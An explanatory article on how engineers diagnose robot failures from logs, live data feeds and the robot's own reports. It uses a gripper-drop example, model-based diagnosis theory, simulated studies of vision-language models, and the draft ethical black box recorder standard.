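# Diagnosing a robot's failure from outside: what logs, live feeds and the robot's own account can show

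## What an operator can and cannot see of a robot

Robot fault diagnosis means finding out why a robot did not do what it should have. The people who do this work rarely see everything the robot computed. They have its stored records, the video and data it transmits while it runs, and its reports on its own condition, which range from a two-digit code to a sentence in English. Manufacturers and programmers choose most of this evidence before anyone knows what will go wrong. Diagnosis matters most for safety-critical robots, which can injure or kill someone if they fail. These include robotaxis, surgical robots, and arms that share a workbench with people.

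The field takes its basic vocabulary from computer engineering. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) distinguish failures, errors and faults, which everyday speech treats as the same thing. A failure is an event in which a system stops delivering correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, so naming the fault is a judgement that can be wrong. In a robot, a fault is a defect or wrong condition in the machine or its software, such as a worn gripper or a wrong setting. It may stay dormant for years and never cause a failure.

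A robot's internal state is the set of values it computes with at a given moment: sensor readings, estimates of its surroundings, plans and commands. A log is a time-stamped record of some of that state. A live feed is the video, audio and status data that reach a person while the robot is running. A self-report is anything the robot states about its condition or actions.

### A dropped part, from sensor to movement

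Suppose a Universal Robots arm with a two-finger Robotiq gripper has to carry oily 3 kg steel parts from a tray to a machine. Only friction keeps a part between the fingers. The gripper's manual, Robotiq's *2F-85 & 2F-140* (2021), gives the weight the fingers can hold as 2Fμ, before any safety margin, where F is the force with which each finger presses and μ is the coefficient of friction. For oily steel, it gives μ as 0.3. A technician has mistakenly set the force to 55 newtons, so friction can hold 33 newtons, and a part weighs about 29. The part stays in the fingers while the arm moves gently but slides out when the arm accelerates quickly upward. The wrong setting is the fault that causes the failure, which is the drop. With lighter parts, the same setting might have gone unnoticed for months.

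The gripper has no touch sensors. According to a Robotiq support article from November 2025, it infers that it is holding an object when its fingers stop short of their target position. It therefore has readings for finger position and motor current, but none that directly indicates slipping. A force sensor in the arm's wrist would register the missing weight if the part fell, but Universal Robots' *Real-Time Data Exchange (RTDE) Guide* lists two force values that the arm can transmit. The raw value includes the part's weight, so it should fall when the part is dropped. The other subtracts the load the arm is supposed to be carrying, so it should stay near zero during the lift and jump when the part is dropped. Anyone who confuses the two will mistake a drop for a pickup.

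Perception software interprets sensor readings. The gripper reports its interpretation as a status code with four possible values. When the part slides out, the fingers close further and the code changes from "stopped by contact while closing" to "in motion" and then to "at requested position". According to the manual, the last value means that the gripper detected no object, or that the object has been lost or dropped. The final code is therefore the same whether the part was never there or is now on the floor, and only the order of the codes distinguishes the two cases. Franka Robotics, another maker of arms, counts a grasp as successful if the distance between the fingers falls within a set band around the expected width, so a wrong object of the right width would also pass. *Human-in-the-loop error detection in an object organization task with a social robot* gives a camera example in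 which an image is overexposed (the fault), the software misses a white glue bottle (the error), and the robot therefore leaves the bottle out when it describes the scene to its human partner (the failure).

The planner works from these beliefs. If the part drops and nothing corrects the belief that it is in the gripper, the arm will still move to the machine with the gripper empty. The sample program in Robotiq's manual would do this. It reads the gripper's status until the grasp is complete, then moves the arm to the release point without reading the status again, and opens the fingers. The gripper can answer 200 requests a second, so a programmer could easily add a check during the move. Without one, the program neither reacts to the drop nor stores any sign of it.

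The controller then converts the plan into target positions, speeds and currents for each of the six joints, and measures the actual values. A live feed can carry both sets up to 500 times a second. In this case they would agree closely, since the arm moved as the program commanded. The arm stores only a history of messages, warnings and errors, plus what Universal Robots calls flight reports, which hold each joint's position, speed, acceleration, current and torque around the moment of a fault. The company's *UR Log Viewer* (2023) describes the program that plots these reports. But the arm stops itself for a suspected collision only when a measured ratio reaches 1, and the loss of 3 kg may not push it that far, so there may be no flight report of the drop. A worker standing nearby would see the part on the floor immediately, but not the joint measurements.

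Some newer robots use a single neural network, such as a vision-language-action model, for both perception and planning. *MANGO* (2026), a paper on testing these models, describes them as taking in camera images, a written instruction and the robot's joint readings, and producing a short sequence of movements for an ordinary controller to carry out. The network may have no separate entry for "part in gripper", so an engineer may not be able to look up whether the robot had registered the part as gripped.

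### The people who have to diagnose

The on-site operator stands next to the robot and has the best view of the scene. *Helping or watching it happen*, a study of how people respond to robot failures, notes that users must often infer the cause of a failure from the robot's visible behaviour. A remote assistant answers the robot's questions or advises it from a distance while it continues to drive itself. The assistant depends on the live feed and cannot walk around the robot to see its other side. The maintenance engineer arrives later and reads the log. An accident investigator arrives later still and has to establish what happened, why it happened, and how to prevent it from happening again.

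An injured person may remember the event vividly but have no access to any data. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, imagine an elderly woman whose neighbour finds her collapsed at home while her care robot wanders about, having failed to call for help. Her family would depend entirely on the manufacturer's goodwill to learn why the robot failed. The draft standard that Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe in *IEEE P7001* names five groups to whom a robot should be transparent: users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, investigators, and lawyers with their expert witnesses. It has no separate group for injured people or remote assistants.

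*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes an accident that volunteers acted out in Bristol in February 2024. "Paul", a warehouse worker in a powered exoskeleton, was lifting a box when it fell on his face. He said the exoskeleton had stopped responding and kept him from shielding himself. His manager thought Paul had made a wrong movement because he was upset after a scuffle with a colleague. The investigators, who did not know the script, found that every value in the log had gone to zero at the time of the fall. The exoskeleton had lost power because the organisers had disconnected it. The log therefore supported Paul's account over his manager's plausible theory. But this was a single staged event, and a total loss of power is about the easiest cause to find in a log.

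### Four places where information is lost

The robot may not sense the event. No sensor in the example above measures friction, and according to the gripper's manual, the fingers can hold a thin object without detecting it. Whether the cause of a failure can be identified can depend entirely on which sensors the robot has. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) simulated a robot arm dropping objects because of a weak grip, a heavy object or a slippery surface. Force and gripper data distinguished these causes almost perfectly, while camera images mostly did not.

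A robot may also sense an event without recording it. The exoskeleton in Bristol had sensors that pick up electrical activity in the wearer's muscles, but a minor fault on the day kept their readings out of the log. The investigators also wanted to know whether Paul had pushed his colleague in the earlier scuffle. The log showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms at the time, which suggested that he had not, but without the muscle data they could not be confident. The logger also recorded its 12 values only once a second, so a shove could have begun and ended between two readings.

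A robot can also report something other than what it recorded. Sun, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Skeptic*, studied simulated robots that run programs written by a language model. In one run the gripper missed a drawer handle and closed on air, and its software reported that the closure was complete. That message was accurate about the command but did not mention the handle. In *Which Hand Was Late?*, Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026) had a vision-language model, a neural network that answers questions about images, diagnose a simulated two-handed robot that turns a key while pushing a door. The model's internal state identified the late hand almost perfectly, but whether its answer did depended on how the researchers worded the question.

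Finally, the recipient of an accurate report may misinterpret it. In the drawer case, the language model took the failed pull as proof that the drawer was mechanically blocked, and the system then reused this explanation in a second task with the same drawer. Sun and colleagues responded with a log that labels each line as a robot reading, a depth-camera observation or an inference. For a failed attempt to pick up a bowl, for instance, the log lists the jaws as closed to 4.0 mm and the nearest surface as 2.6 cm further on, and labels "no object between the pads" as an inference. The model then wrongly declared an average of 8.5 out of 60 tasks impossible, down from 19.5. The labels may not account for all of this improvement, since the researchers also tightened the rule for which lessons the system could reuse.

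People make the same kind of mistake, and the manufacturer's documentation can sometimes contribute to it. In Robotiq's manual, code 0x02 means contact while the fingers are closing and 0x01 means contact while they are opening, but the company's support article reverses them.

### Why so little comes out

Operators see only part of a robot's data, partly because there is so much of it. One reading of a single quantity for six joints takes 48 bytes, so 500 readings a second come to only about 86 megabytes an hour. Uncompressed high-definition video at 30 frames a second comes to roughly 670 gigabytes an hour, so robots have to compress it, keep only part of it or discard it. Live feeds also have gaps. When the controller of a Universal Robots arm runs short of computing power, it skips some messages and sends only the latest data, so the record may have the most gaps when the controller is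 busiest.

Proprietary formats and tools also limit what an operator can see. Universal Robots is fairly open and publishes both the list of values its arms transmit and a software library for reading them. But its log viewer runs only on Windows, it reserves some status values for internal use, and it advises users to leave "developer messages" to experts. The company also holds users responsible for anything they conclude from the viewer, and refers service cases to the distributor. The reasons behind a robot's high-level decisions are even harder to obtain because, as Winfield, Booth and colleagues point out, they are in internal processes that outsiders cannot normally reach through the robot's programming interface.

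Full access to a learned neural network would not by itself explain a robot's failure. The network's internal state is a very long list of numbers, and an engineer could store all of them without finding an entry that can be read as a reason. P7001's drafters wondered whether a system counts as transparent if people can inspect all its parts and still not understand its behaviour. Bonin and colleagues found the late hand in their model's numbers, but they already had the right answer for each attempt from the simulation's recorded trace, and an investigator starting on a real accident does not have that answer.

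### Deciding whether the robot may move again

A factory can take a week to work out why a steel part fell. But when a person is under a robot arm, inside an exoskeleton or in front of a car, someone has to decide within seconds or minutes whether the machine may move, usually before anyone knows the cause. Keeping it still can do harm. In the Bristol scenario, the paramedic could not move Paul's injured arm because the exoskeleton had gone stiff, and taking it off took time. The investigators recommended a fail-safe so that a power cut could not freeze the exoskeleton under load. Letting the machine move can be worse. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco pulled away with a pedestrian beneath it.

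Pathak and Krishna quantify a milder version of this choice. Their robot can act on its own diagnosis or ask a person, who is right 80% of the time. The model uses invented values for lost time, with 1 unit for a correct repair, 10 more for a wrong one, and 3 for a question. It does not include injury. With these values, the robot should act alone only if its diagnosis has at least a 59% chance of being right. If a wrong repair adds 100 units instead, the same formula gives a threshold of about 91%. A robot can apply such a threshold only if someone has measured its accuracy on earlier failures of the same kind, which nobody has done for a new kind of failure.

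## Working out which faults the data can reveal

Engineers call a fault diagnosable if they can distinguish it from the alternatives using the available data. If two faults produce identical data, telling them apart requires another sensor, a test or a witness. Engineers can try to deduce whether a fault is diagnosable from a description of how the machine works. They can also cause many known failures and count how often the data reveal the cause.

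### Deducing the suspects

The deductive approach developed from work on troubleshooting electronic circuits. *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) starts from a description of how each component behaves when it works and how the components connect. If an observation contradicts this description, at least one component must be faulty. A set of components is a diagnosis if the description and the observation are consistent with every other component working, and no proper subset of it also meets this condition. The method doesn't need a list of the ways a component can break or statistics on past breakdowns.

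Reiter works through a circuit with three multipliers (M1, M2, M3) and two adders (A1, A2), as do de Kleer and Williams (1987) in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*. With the chosen inputs, each multiplier should output 6. A1 adds the results of M1 and M2, and A2 adds those of M2 and M3, so both adders should output 12. In fact, A1 outputs 10 and A2 outputs 12.

A1, M1 and M2 cannot all be working, or A1 would give 12. A set of parts that cannot all be working is called a conflict. A1, M1, M3 and A2 form a less obvious one. If A1 and M1 work, M2 must have put out 4 to make the total 10. If M3 and A2 also work, A2 should then have given 4 + 6 = 10, which it did not. Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the sets that contain at least one member of every conflict and no unnecessary members, which he calls minimal hitting sets. This circuit has four: A1 alone, M1 alone, M2 with M3, and M2 with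 A2. Someone who checked only the parts feeding the wrong output would miss M3 and A2.

De Kleer and Williams narrow the list by picking the measurement that should leave the least uncertainty on average, calculated as the expected entropy of the remaining candidates. Here they would measure M1's output, because it separates the two single-component suspects. The output should be 4 if M1 is faulty and 6 if A1 is. Reiter adds that a measurement which contradicts none of the current diagnoses provides no new information. A measurement can also replace the current diagnoses with more complicated ones. If M2 outputs 5, all four diagnoses fail, and four new ones replace them, each with three faulty components.

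De Kleer and Williams assume that measuring does not disturb the device and that no component changes its behaviour over time. The second assumption excludes intermittent faults, such as a loose cable, which are fairly common in moving machines. The method also needs a description of correct behaviour for every part, and nobody can write one for a large neural network.

### Two gripper faults, one log

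The same reasoning applies to the gripper described earlier, whose fingers can hold a weight of up to 2Fμ. Suppose the commanded force is now 100 newtons, and the steel parts normally have a friction coefficient of 0.3. The fingers can hold 60 newtons, about twice the weight of a 3 kg part. Then the gripper drops a part during a slow lift.

Worn gearing might be letting only 40 newtons reach the fingers, although the motor works as hard as ever. Friction can then hold 2 × 40 × 0.3 = 24 newtons, less than the 29 needed to hold the part. Or the gripper may be fine and the part may carry a heavier oil that lowers the friction coefficient to 0.12, so friction can again hold only 2 × 100 × 0.12 = 24 newtons. The requested force, motor current, finger positions and status codes in the log are the same in both cases. The drop depends only on the product of the force and the coefficient, so nothing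 that happens after the part starts to slide can show which explanation is right.

In Reiter's terms there is one conflict, between the gearing and the part's surface, and therefore two diagnoses. A force sensor in the fingertip would distinguish between them, but one in the wrist would not, since it would register the same loss of weight either way. If the surface is normal, the part can fall only if the fingers press with less than 49 newtons, and if the gearing is normal, they press with 100. A reading of 40 therefore points to the gearing and a reading of 100 to the oil. A reading of 70 would mean both are at fault.

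A technician without that sensor could try a part from an earlier batch, which a healthy gripper would hold and a worn one would drop. Wiping the oily part clean and trying again is riskier, because if wiping raised the coefficient above 0.37, even the worn gripper would hold the part, and the technician would wrongly blame the oil.

### Faults as hidden events

Waiting for another attempt can also show why the gripper dropped a part. If oily parts turn up one at a time and oil caused the drop, the gripper will hold the next part. If worn gearing caused it, the gripper will drop every part of that weight. But if the whole batch is oily, the drops will continue in both cases, and the log won't show which cause is responsible.

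Control engineers have a definition of a diagnosable fault, which Sampath and colleagues published in 1995. It models a machine's history as a sequence of events, only some of which appear in the record. *Active Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems* (Sampath et al., 1998) describes failures as unobservable events that an engineer infers from the observable ones. A fault is diagnosable if, once it has happened and the machine has run on for long enough, every history that fits the record includes the fault. Formally, let P(s) be the record that a history s leaves, meaning s with its unobservable events removed. A fault f is diagnosable if there is some number n such that, for every history s ending in f and every continuation t of at least n events, every history w with P(w) = P(st) also contains f.

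An engineer can check whether a fault is diagnosable before building anything. *Diagnosability of Discrete-Event Systems with Uncertain Observations* credits Jiang and colleagues with the twin-plant method, which does this in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the model. The method pairs the model with a copy of itself and searches for two histories, one with the fault and one without, that could produce the same record forever. If such a pair exists, the fault is not diagnosable.

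The approach suits failures that change how a machine behaves without stopping it. A robot that has stopped produces no further events, so any remaining ambiguity about the fault can't be resolved. The definition is also strict enough to exclude data that identify a fault correctly 95% of the time, though most maintenance engineers would find such data useful.

### Measuring what each sensor reveals

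Pathak and Krishna measured diagnosability instead of deducing it. The stated cause of a real accident is itself somebody's conclusion, so it can't serve as a certain answer to check a diagnosis against. They therefore used a simulated arm that picks up an object and carries it to a goal, and injected a known cause of failure into each run. They required the scripted arm to succeed at least 95% of the time without an injected cause, so that a failure was very probably due to the injection. They kept 2,200 failures in each of three families.

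The grasp family covers the drops described earlier, caused by a weak grip, a heavy object or a slippery surface. In the detection family, the robot cannot find the object because the object is absent or 40% to 95% hidden, the instruction uses a name the robot does not know, or the light is dim. In the placement family, the robot cannot put the object down because the container is closed, nearly full or out of reach.

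Pathak and Krishna then trained classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples, to identify the injected cause from one kind of data at a time. High accuracy shows that the information is in the data, unless the classifier is relying on an accidental clue. They used three checks to guard against this. They retrained each classifier on scrambled labels, which should reduce its accuracy to that of guessing. They tested each classifier on camera angles and scene appearances that were not in its training data, and rejected it if its accuracy advantage over guessing fell by more than a quarter. They also took the training and test examples from different simulation runs, so that near-copies of one failure could not appear in both sets.

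| Failure family | Data | Accuracy | Always guessing the commonest cause | Accuracy from new camera angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | Force and gripper readings | 0.986 | 0.347 | Does not apply |
| Grasp | Images, best classifier | 0.545 | 0.347 | 0.506 |
| Detection | Images | 0.910 | 0.315 | 0.813 |
| Placement | Images | 0.998 | 0.397 | 0.605 |

The force result held across fault severities. A classifier trained only on mild faults or only on severe ones still scored at least 0.95 on the other kind, so it had not merely learned that one cause tends to produce bigger disturbances. For images, Pathak and Krishna tried increasingly capable classifiers. Using two still pictures gave a score of 0.442, adding motion raised it to 0.503, and a large pretrained vision network reached 0.545. A network trained on whole video clips scored only 0.531.

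They acknowledge that part of this contrast comes from how they built the test. The simulator's images never show grip force, mass or friction, but they necessarily show that an object is hidden or a room is dark. A single picture taken before the robot moved was enough to diagnose detection failures with an accuracy of 0.912. But the experiment also established that ordinary force readings contain nearly everything needed to separate the three grasp causes, which nobody could have assumed in advance.

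Pathak and Krishna reject the placement score of 0.998, although it looks like the best result in the table. One of the injected causes moves the container, so the classifier could do well by learning where in the picture the container usually appears, a shortcut that works only while the camera stays in place. From new angles, accuracy fell to 0.605, a loss of about two-thirds of the margin over guessing, compared with about a sixth for detection failures. They tried to remove the shortcut by evening out the contrast of the images, but it mostly remained, and accuracy from new angles rose only to 0.683.

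A camera may still be able to show why a placement failed. A container out of reach is in a different place from one within reach, and a better classifier might work out its distance from any angle. But a company that fitted the camera because of the 0.998 result could lose most of the benefit if someone bumped the mount.

### When the robot should ask

Pathak and Krishna's rule for acting or asking a person rests on p, the probability that the robot's own diagnosis is right. It uses the costs given earlier: 1 unit for a correct repair, W = 10 more for a wrong one and A = 3 for a question. The person names the right cause with probability c = 0.80, gives a useless reply 15% of the time and names a wrong cause with probability w = 0.05. After a useless reply the robot falls back on its own diagnosis. The expected costs are:

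- Acting: 1 + 10(1 − p) = 11 − 10p
- Asking: 3 + 0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × (11 − 10p) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5p

A robot that is right 40% of the time has an expected loss of 7.0 if it acts and 5.4 if it asks, so it should ask. At 80%, the expected losses are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. The two are equal at p = 5/8.5, or about 0.588, which is the 59% threshold given earlier. The paper's general formula for this threshold simplifies to (cW − A) / ((c + w)W). The threshold rises to 0.82 if the penalty for asking is 1 unit and falls to 0.24 if it is 6 units. If the penalty is 10 units, the robot should never ask.

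In the simplified formula, the threshold never exceeds 0.80/0.85, or about 94%, however large W becomes, because the person can be wrong too. Under the rule, a robot that is 95% sure should therefore act alone even if a mistake would kill someone. This follows only because the rule requires the robot to attempt some repair, with or without advice. For a robot that is pinning a person, the rule also has to include the option of staying still until someone arrives, and account for the harm that waiting could do.

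The probability p describes how well a particular diagnoser performs, rather than how identifiable the fault is. A weak grip may be almost perfectly identifiable from force data, but a robot that interprets those data badly should still ask. Pathak and Krishna recommend staging failures of each type before a robot enters service, measuring how often it diagnoses them correctly, and measuring again whenever the robot's model or surroundings change.

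### What six models did with the evidence

The researchers tested six open vision-language models with 7 to 16 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Each model was given eight frames of a failed attempt and chose from a list of causes that ended with "cannot be determined". Some models appeared more cautious than others until the researchers moved that option to the beginning of the list. Qwen2.5-VL had chosen it for every grasp failure, but after the move it did so for 3% to 6% of them. In 33 of 35 cases it chose whichever option came second. Only the two Cosmos models kept answering "cannot be determined" for grasp failures in every arrangement of the list.

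The models' answers were also poor. On grasp failures, no model did better from images than always guessing the most common cause. Pathak and Krishna say the same of detection failures, but their figures show two models slightly ahead of guessing. With the refusal option removed, Pixtral scored 0.417 and Cosmos3-Nano 0.389, against 0.306 for guessing. With 36 test cases, those leads amount to four and three cases, so they may be luck, and both scores are far below the 0.910 that a simple classifier reached. When given one sentence describing the scene, the models chose the right cause at least 90% of the time, so they could reason from a fact once they had it. When asked for a diagnosis in their own words, two of them attributed failures with mostly hidden objects to the grip or the arm's movement, and never mentioned the light when it was dim.

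The models' stated confidence did not indicate whether their answers were right. Qwen2.5-VL gave 50 out of 100 for every grasp failure. Cosmos-Reason2 gave 100 every time, even when it answered that the cause could not be determined. When the researchers removed that option, the scores varied but were still unrelated to accuracy. The only informative signal they found was the probability Pixtral assigned internally to its chosen answer when it had force data. An operator reading only Pixtral's stated confidence would not see that probability.

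Giving the models the force readings as ten lines of text helped somewhat. Four of the six then beat guessing on grasp failures, scoring 0.457 to 0.543 against 0.400. That is a lead of two to five cases out of 35, and the scores are still far below 0.986. The improvement suggests that an operator should check whether a model has received the relevant sensor data before concluding that it cannot diagnose a failure.

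The models were no better at deciding when to ask. A model that is right about 32% of the time should ask as long as the penalty for a question is below about 5.3 units. Qwen2.5-VL, Pixtral and Cosmos3-Nano always asked, whatever the stated penalty, and Llama asked in fewer than 30% of cases even when the penalty was low. When they asked, four models were right 70% to 81% of the time, which is roughly as reliable as the person answering.

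That person was simulated by a script, which replied in nearly the same words as the listed options and ignored how the model had phrased its question. When the researchers reworded the same information as a bystander might, for instance by saying that only half of the object was visible, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy fell from 0.788 to 0.538 and Cosmos3-Nano's from 0.771 to 0.480. Accuracy would probably be lower still with real operators, who also sometimes hedge or answer a different question from the one they were asked.

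### "This classifier could not tell" and "nobody could tell"

A classifier that passes the checks proves that the information is in the data, but one that fails doesn't prove that the information is missing, because a better classifier or a person might still find it. Pathak and Krishna therefore describe 0.55 as the point where their image classifiers levelled off, not as a limit. They did not test whether people do better with the same video, and they note that their simulated images lack cues such as the sag of a loaded arm.

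People may be able to infer some things that video does not show directly, such as an object's weight, from how a robot moves. *Predictive Mechanisms Are Not Involved the Same Way during Human-Human vs. Human-Machine Interactions*, a review, describes an experiment by Sciutti and colleagues in which volunteers watched films of a humanoid robot lifting an object that always looked the same but weighed anything from 100 to 400 grams. They judged its weight as accurately as when they watched a human lift it. But the experimenters had made the robot's movements vary with the weight as a person's would, and the movements of an arm that follows a fixed script may not reveal the weight. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *I Can Tell What I Am Doing*, came closer to testing whether people can diagnose failures from video. They asked 24 people to say when and why a real household robot had failed,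 using either video alone or video with sensor readings, among other displays. The study included only four failures, all from one task, which is too few to establish which causes video hides.

Cameras look more useful in tests on recorded robot runs. *ProTracer* (Dong, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues, 2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro, a larger commercial model, sort failures into ten types, such as handling the wrong object or putting it in the wrong place. Given images and a written summary of the gripper's and arm's movements, the model named the correct type in 73% of cases. This fell to 57% without the movement data and 15% without images. Movement data mattered more for timing. The model placed the start of the failure within half a second in 71% of cases with the movement data and 31% without it. In one run, the gripper opened too early at 13.7 seconds, but the spill this caused became visible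 only at 16.4 seconds.

These figures do not contradict the simulated ones, because Dong and colleagues sorted failures by what the robot did wrong, which a camera can often show, while Pathak and Krishna wanted to know why the object slipped. The studies also got their correct answers from different sources. For Dong and colleagues, six annotators labelled the recorded failures after looking at the video and the movement data, and agreed on the type 94% of the time. They could not have labelled a cause that left no trace in either, so this kind of test provides little evidence about undiagnosable faults.

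To show that nobody could identify a fault from the data, one has to argue from how the data arise, as with the two gripper faults. Bonin and colleagues found such a case in a simulated robot with one hand holding a key and the other on a door. The lock opened only if the robot pushed hard enough while holding the key turned. The required force varied randomly between attempts, from 20 to 700 newtons, and no sensor measured it. When the key hand was late, the push ended before the key turned. The robot pushed equally hard each time on a given door, so whether that push would have been strong enough depended only on the required force.

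Before training any classifier on these cases, Bonin and colleagues calculated that the best possible score from sensor data was exactly 0.500, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The classifiers that used sensor data scored at most 0.554. A classifier that was given the state of the latch, which reflects the hidden number, scored 1.000.

A low score can also mean that the classifiers failed to extract information that was there. When the same researchers started the two arms at random times, classifiers using arm positions, commands or images scored no more than 0.65 at telling which hand was late. Yet a single number, the delay between the two arms' starting times, separated the late cases almost perfectly.

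Recognising that the cause of a failure can't be identified can help repair it. Bonin and colleagues replayed 386 failed attempts, allowing two tries at each. A policy that always chose a single cause, either bad timing or too little force, repaired 211. Another policy checked only whether the two hands had acted at the same time and made the matching correction. If that failed, it made both corrections. It repaired 297, as many as a policy that was given the true cause, although it succeeded less often on the first try (200 against 289). One correction was to push three times as far, which is acceptable with a cabinet door but not with a person in the way.

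## Choosing what to record and keeping it safe

Force readings can distinguish a weak grip from a heavy part, but only if the robot stored them and nothing has erased them since. An event data recorder is a device or program that keeps data from the moments around an accident. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea to 1958, when larger aircraft began to carry flight data recorders. Modern flight recorders store more than 1,000 quantities. Cars and lorries carry recorders too, and some vehicle rules now require them.

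Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed that robots should carry a black box recorder. They called it "ethical" because they think it would be irresponsible to put a social robot, one designed to interact with people, into use without one. *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield, 2022) turns the proposal into a draft open standard, which anyone may implement without paying a fee. Winfield calls the draft incomplete because it covers only the data and their format.

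### What the ethical black box stores

A recorder that follows the draft holds three types of record. One "meta data" record names the robot, its manufacturer and the person responsible for it. One "data data" record gives the number of stored records and the times of the oldest and newest. The rest are "robot data" records, which can hold motor commands and actual positions, sensor readings, battery level, pictures, sound, users' commands and the robot's replies. Nearly all of these fields are optional, so a robot could comply with the draft while storing almost nothing useful.

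One optional field holds a four-digit decision code and a reason in words. In the draft's example, a wheeled robot turns left because of "obstacle detected". Two of its eight infrared sensors read 0.23 and 0.15 while the other six read 0.05, so an investigator can check the reason against the readings. The draft leaves the manufacturer or operator to define each code, so an investigator would need their key.

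Data may flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that the recorder cannot disturb the robot. Winfield and colleagues concede that a robot would break this rule if it consulted its own log to answer "Why did you just do that?" The team built trial recorders for the MiRo robot and for the e-puck, a small robot with two motors. Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021) explains that much of the code can be the same for every robot, but a programmer must still list each robot's data fields and write the function that fetches its readings.

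### Buffers, clocks and power cuts

A continuous recorder stores readings whenever the robot is on. Its memory is finite, so it normally uses a ring buffer, which overwrites the oldest data once it is full. A triggered recorder also fills a ring buffer, but saves a permanent copy when a reading crosses a set limit, such as the deceleration that fires an airbag. It usually records for a few more seconds so that the saved file covers the time before and after the event.

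The draft describes a continuous recorder. It suggests storing movements and short-range sensor readings every 2 seconds and a camera picture every 10, for a total of six records every 10 seconds. A buffer of 400 records, as in one of the draft's examples, would then cover about 11 minutes. In the scenario of the elderly woman whose care robot fails to call for help, the recorder would already have overwritten all data about the fall if a neighbour arrived half an hour after it.

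Those rates may suit a slow robot in a living room, but a part that slips from a gripper falls one metre in 0.45 seconds. A recorder that takes a reading every 2 seconds would probably capture the arm only before and after the drop. To see how an event unfolded, an investigator needs several readings taken during it.

Accurate timing also depends on the clocks agreeing. Suppose the gripper's log shows the grip weakening at 7.2 seconds and the arm's log shows a jolt at 7.4. If the gripper's clock is 0.3 seconds slow, the jolt came first and may have caused the slip. The draft therefore requires each robot data record to carry both the recorder's time and the robot's. An error in the paper shows how a timestamp can mislead. A user's "Run" command sits between records from 08:40:38 and 08:40:40, but its timestamp is 08:40:27.1, the same as an earlier "Halt" command's. An investigator who sorted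 the records by time would conclude that someone had sent both commands at once.

A robot can act differently on the same readings under different software, so a recorder should store the software version every time the robot starts. The draft requires the recorder's software version but makes the robot's optional. It also keeps only one meta data record, so after an update an investigator might not know which version had produced the older readings.

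Each record ends with a checksum, a short number calculated from its contents. The draft proposes a non-cryptographic one, which would reveal accidental damage but not tampering, because anyone who edits a record can calculate a new checksum. In a stronger design, each record includes a cryptographic hash of the previous one, and the latest record is signed with a key that neither the operator nor the manufacturer holds. A changed record would then no longer match the hash stored in the next one. But a signature can't prevent someone from deleting the whole log, and it can't show that the sensors were accurate.

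A recorder also needs enough power of its own to finish writing if the robot's supply fails. The exoskeleton in the Bristol exercise sent its data by Bluetooth to a laptop, so the log continued after the exoskeleton lost power. But a row of zeros in a log can mean either that the robot has lost power or that the recorder is faulty. Winfield and colleagues therefore suggest a "heartbeat", a regular entry meaning only that the robot is powered up and working. A broken radio link would stop the heartbeat too, so the laptop should also log the state of the link.

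### Replaying a learned controller

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) predicted that a record of a robot's ethical reasoning would allow an investigator to discover "exactly why" it made a wrong decision. That is plausible for a robot that follows written rules, since the log can name the rule that applied. A neural network that turns camera images directly into movements has no such rule to log. But an investigator can run the network again on the same inputs, provided that the recorder kept everything that affected the output:

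- the network's exact weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and the software that prepared its inputs
- the images as the network received them, since compressed video is only an approximation
- the written instruction and the joint readings
- anything carried over from earlier steps, such as previous images or an unfinished sequence of movements
- any random numbers, because some controllers start each movement from random noise
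- the time at which each image arrived and the time at which the network used it, because a late image can cause a wrong movement

The recorder should also keep both the network's output and the command that reached the motors, since a safety limit may have altered the output along the way. If the replay reproduces the stored output, the recorded inputs are probably complete. If it doesn't, an input may be missing, or the second computer may round numbers differently.

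A network with 7 billion weights of 2 bytes each takes up 14 GB. The manufacturer can archive each version once, so the robot only needs to log a hash that identifies the version it is running. This works only if the manufacturer keeps old versions for as long as anyone might need to investigate them.

### What an hour of data takes up

The table assumes a seven-joint robot arm that runs around the clock and stores three values for each joint, such as position, speed and torque. Timestamps would add about a tenth to the size of the joint data.

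| Data | Assumptions | Per hour | Time to fill 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint readings | 7 joints, three 4-byte values each, 1,000 readings a second | 0.30 GB | 138 days |
| Wrist force | Six 4-byte values, 1,000 readings a second | 0.09 GB | 482 days |
| Images for the neural network | Two 224 × 224 colour images, 10 times a second, uncompressed | 10.8 GB | 3.8 days |
| Camera video | Eight cameras at 5 Mbit/s each | 18 GB | 2.3 days |

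The joint and force readings would take up about 2% of the space if the robot stored them with the video. Cutting them to one reading every 2 seconds would save almost no space and lose the record of the slip. Because these readings can show a cause that video misses, as in Pathak and Krishna's grasp tests, it makes sense to keep them at the full rate for months and delete video first when space runs out.

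Some video is still necessary, for instance to show that a room was dark. A rolling buffer of a day or two would cover most accidents that people notice promptly. The draft standard stores pictures as hexadecimal text, which doubles their size. Saving one 307,200-byte picture this way every 10 seconds takes 0.22 GB an hour, almost three-quarters as much as all the joint readings in the table.

### Failures that never trip the trigger

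A triggered recorder saves storage space but depends on the robot to detect that something has happened. Suppose an arm saves the last 30 seconds of data when its collision measure reaches 1, and dropping a 3 kg part raises the measure only to 0.6. The arm keeps working, and by the time a technician finds the part on the floor five minutes later, it has overwritten the buffer ten times and the recording of the drop is lost.

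A trigger relies on the robot's own judgement of what is happening, so whatever misleads the robot can also stop the recorder from saving. If the care robot's recorder saved data only when the robot detected a fall, it would save nothing when the robot missed one, which is the failure investigators would most need to examine.

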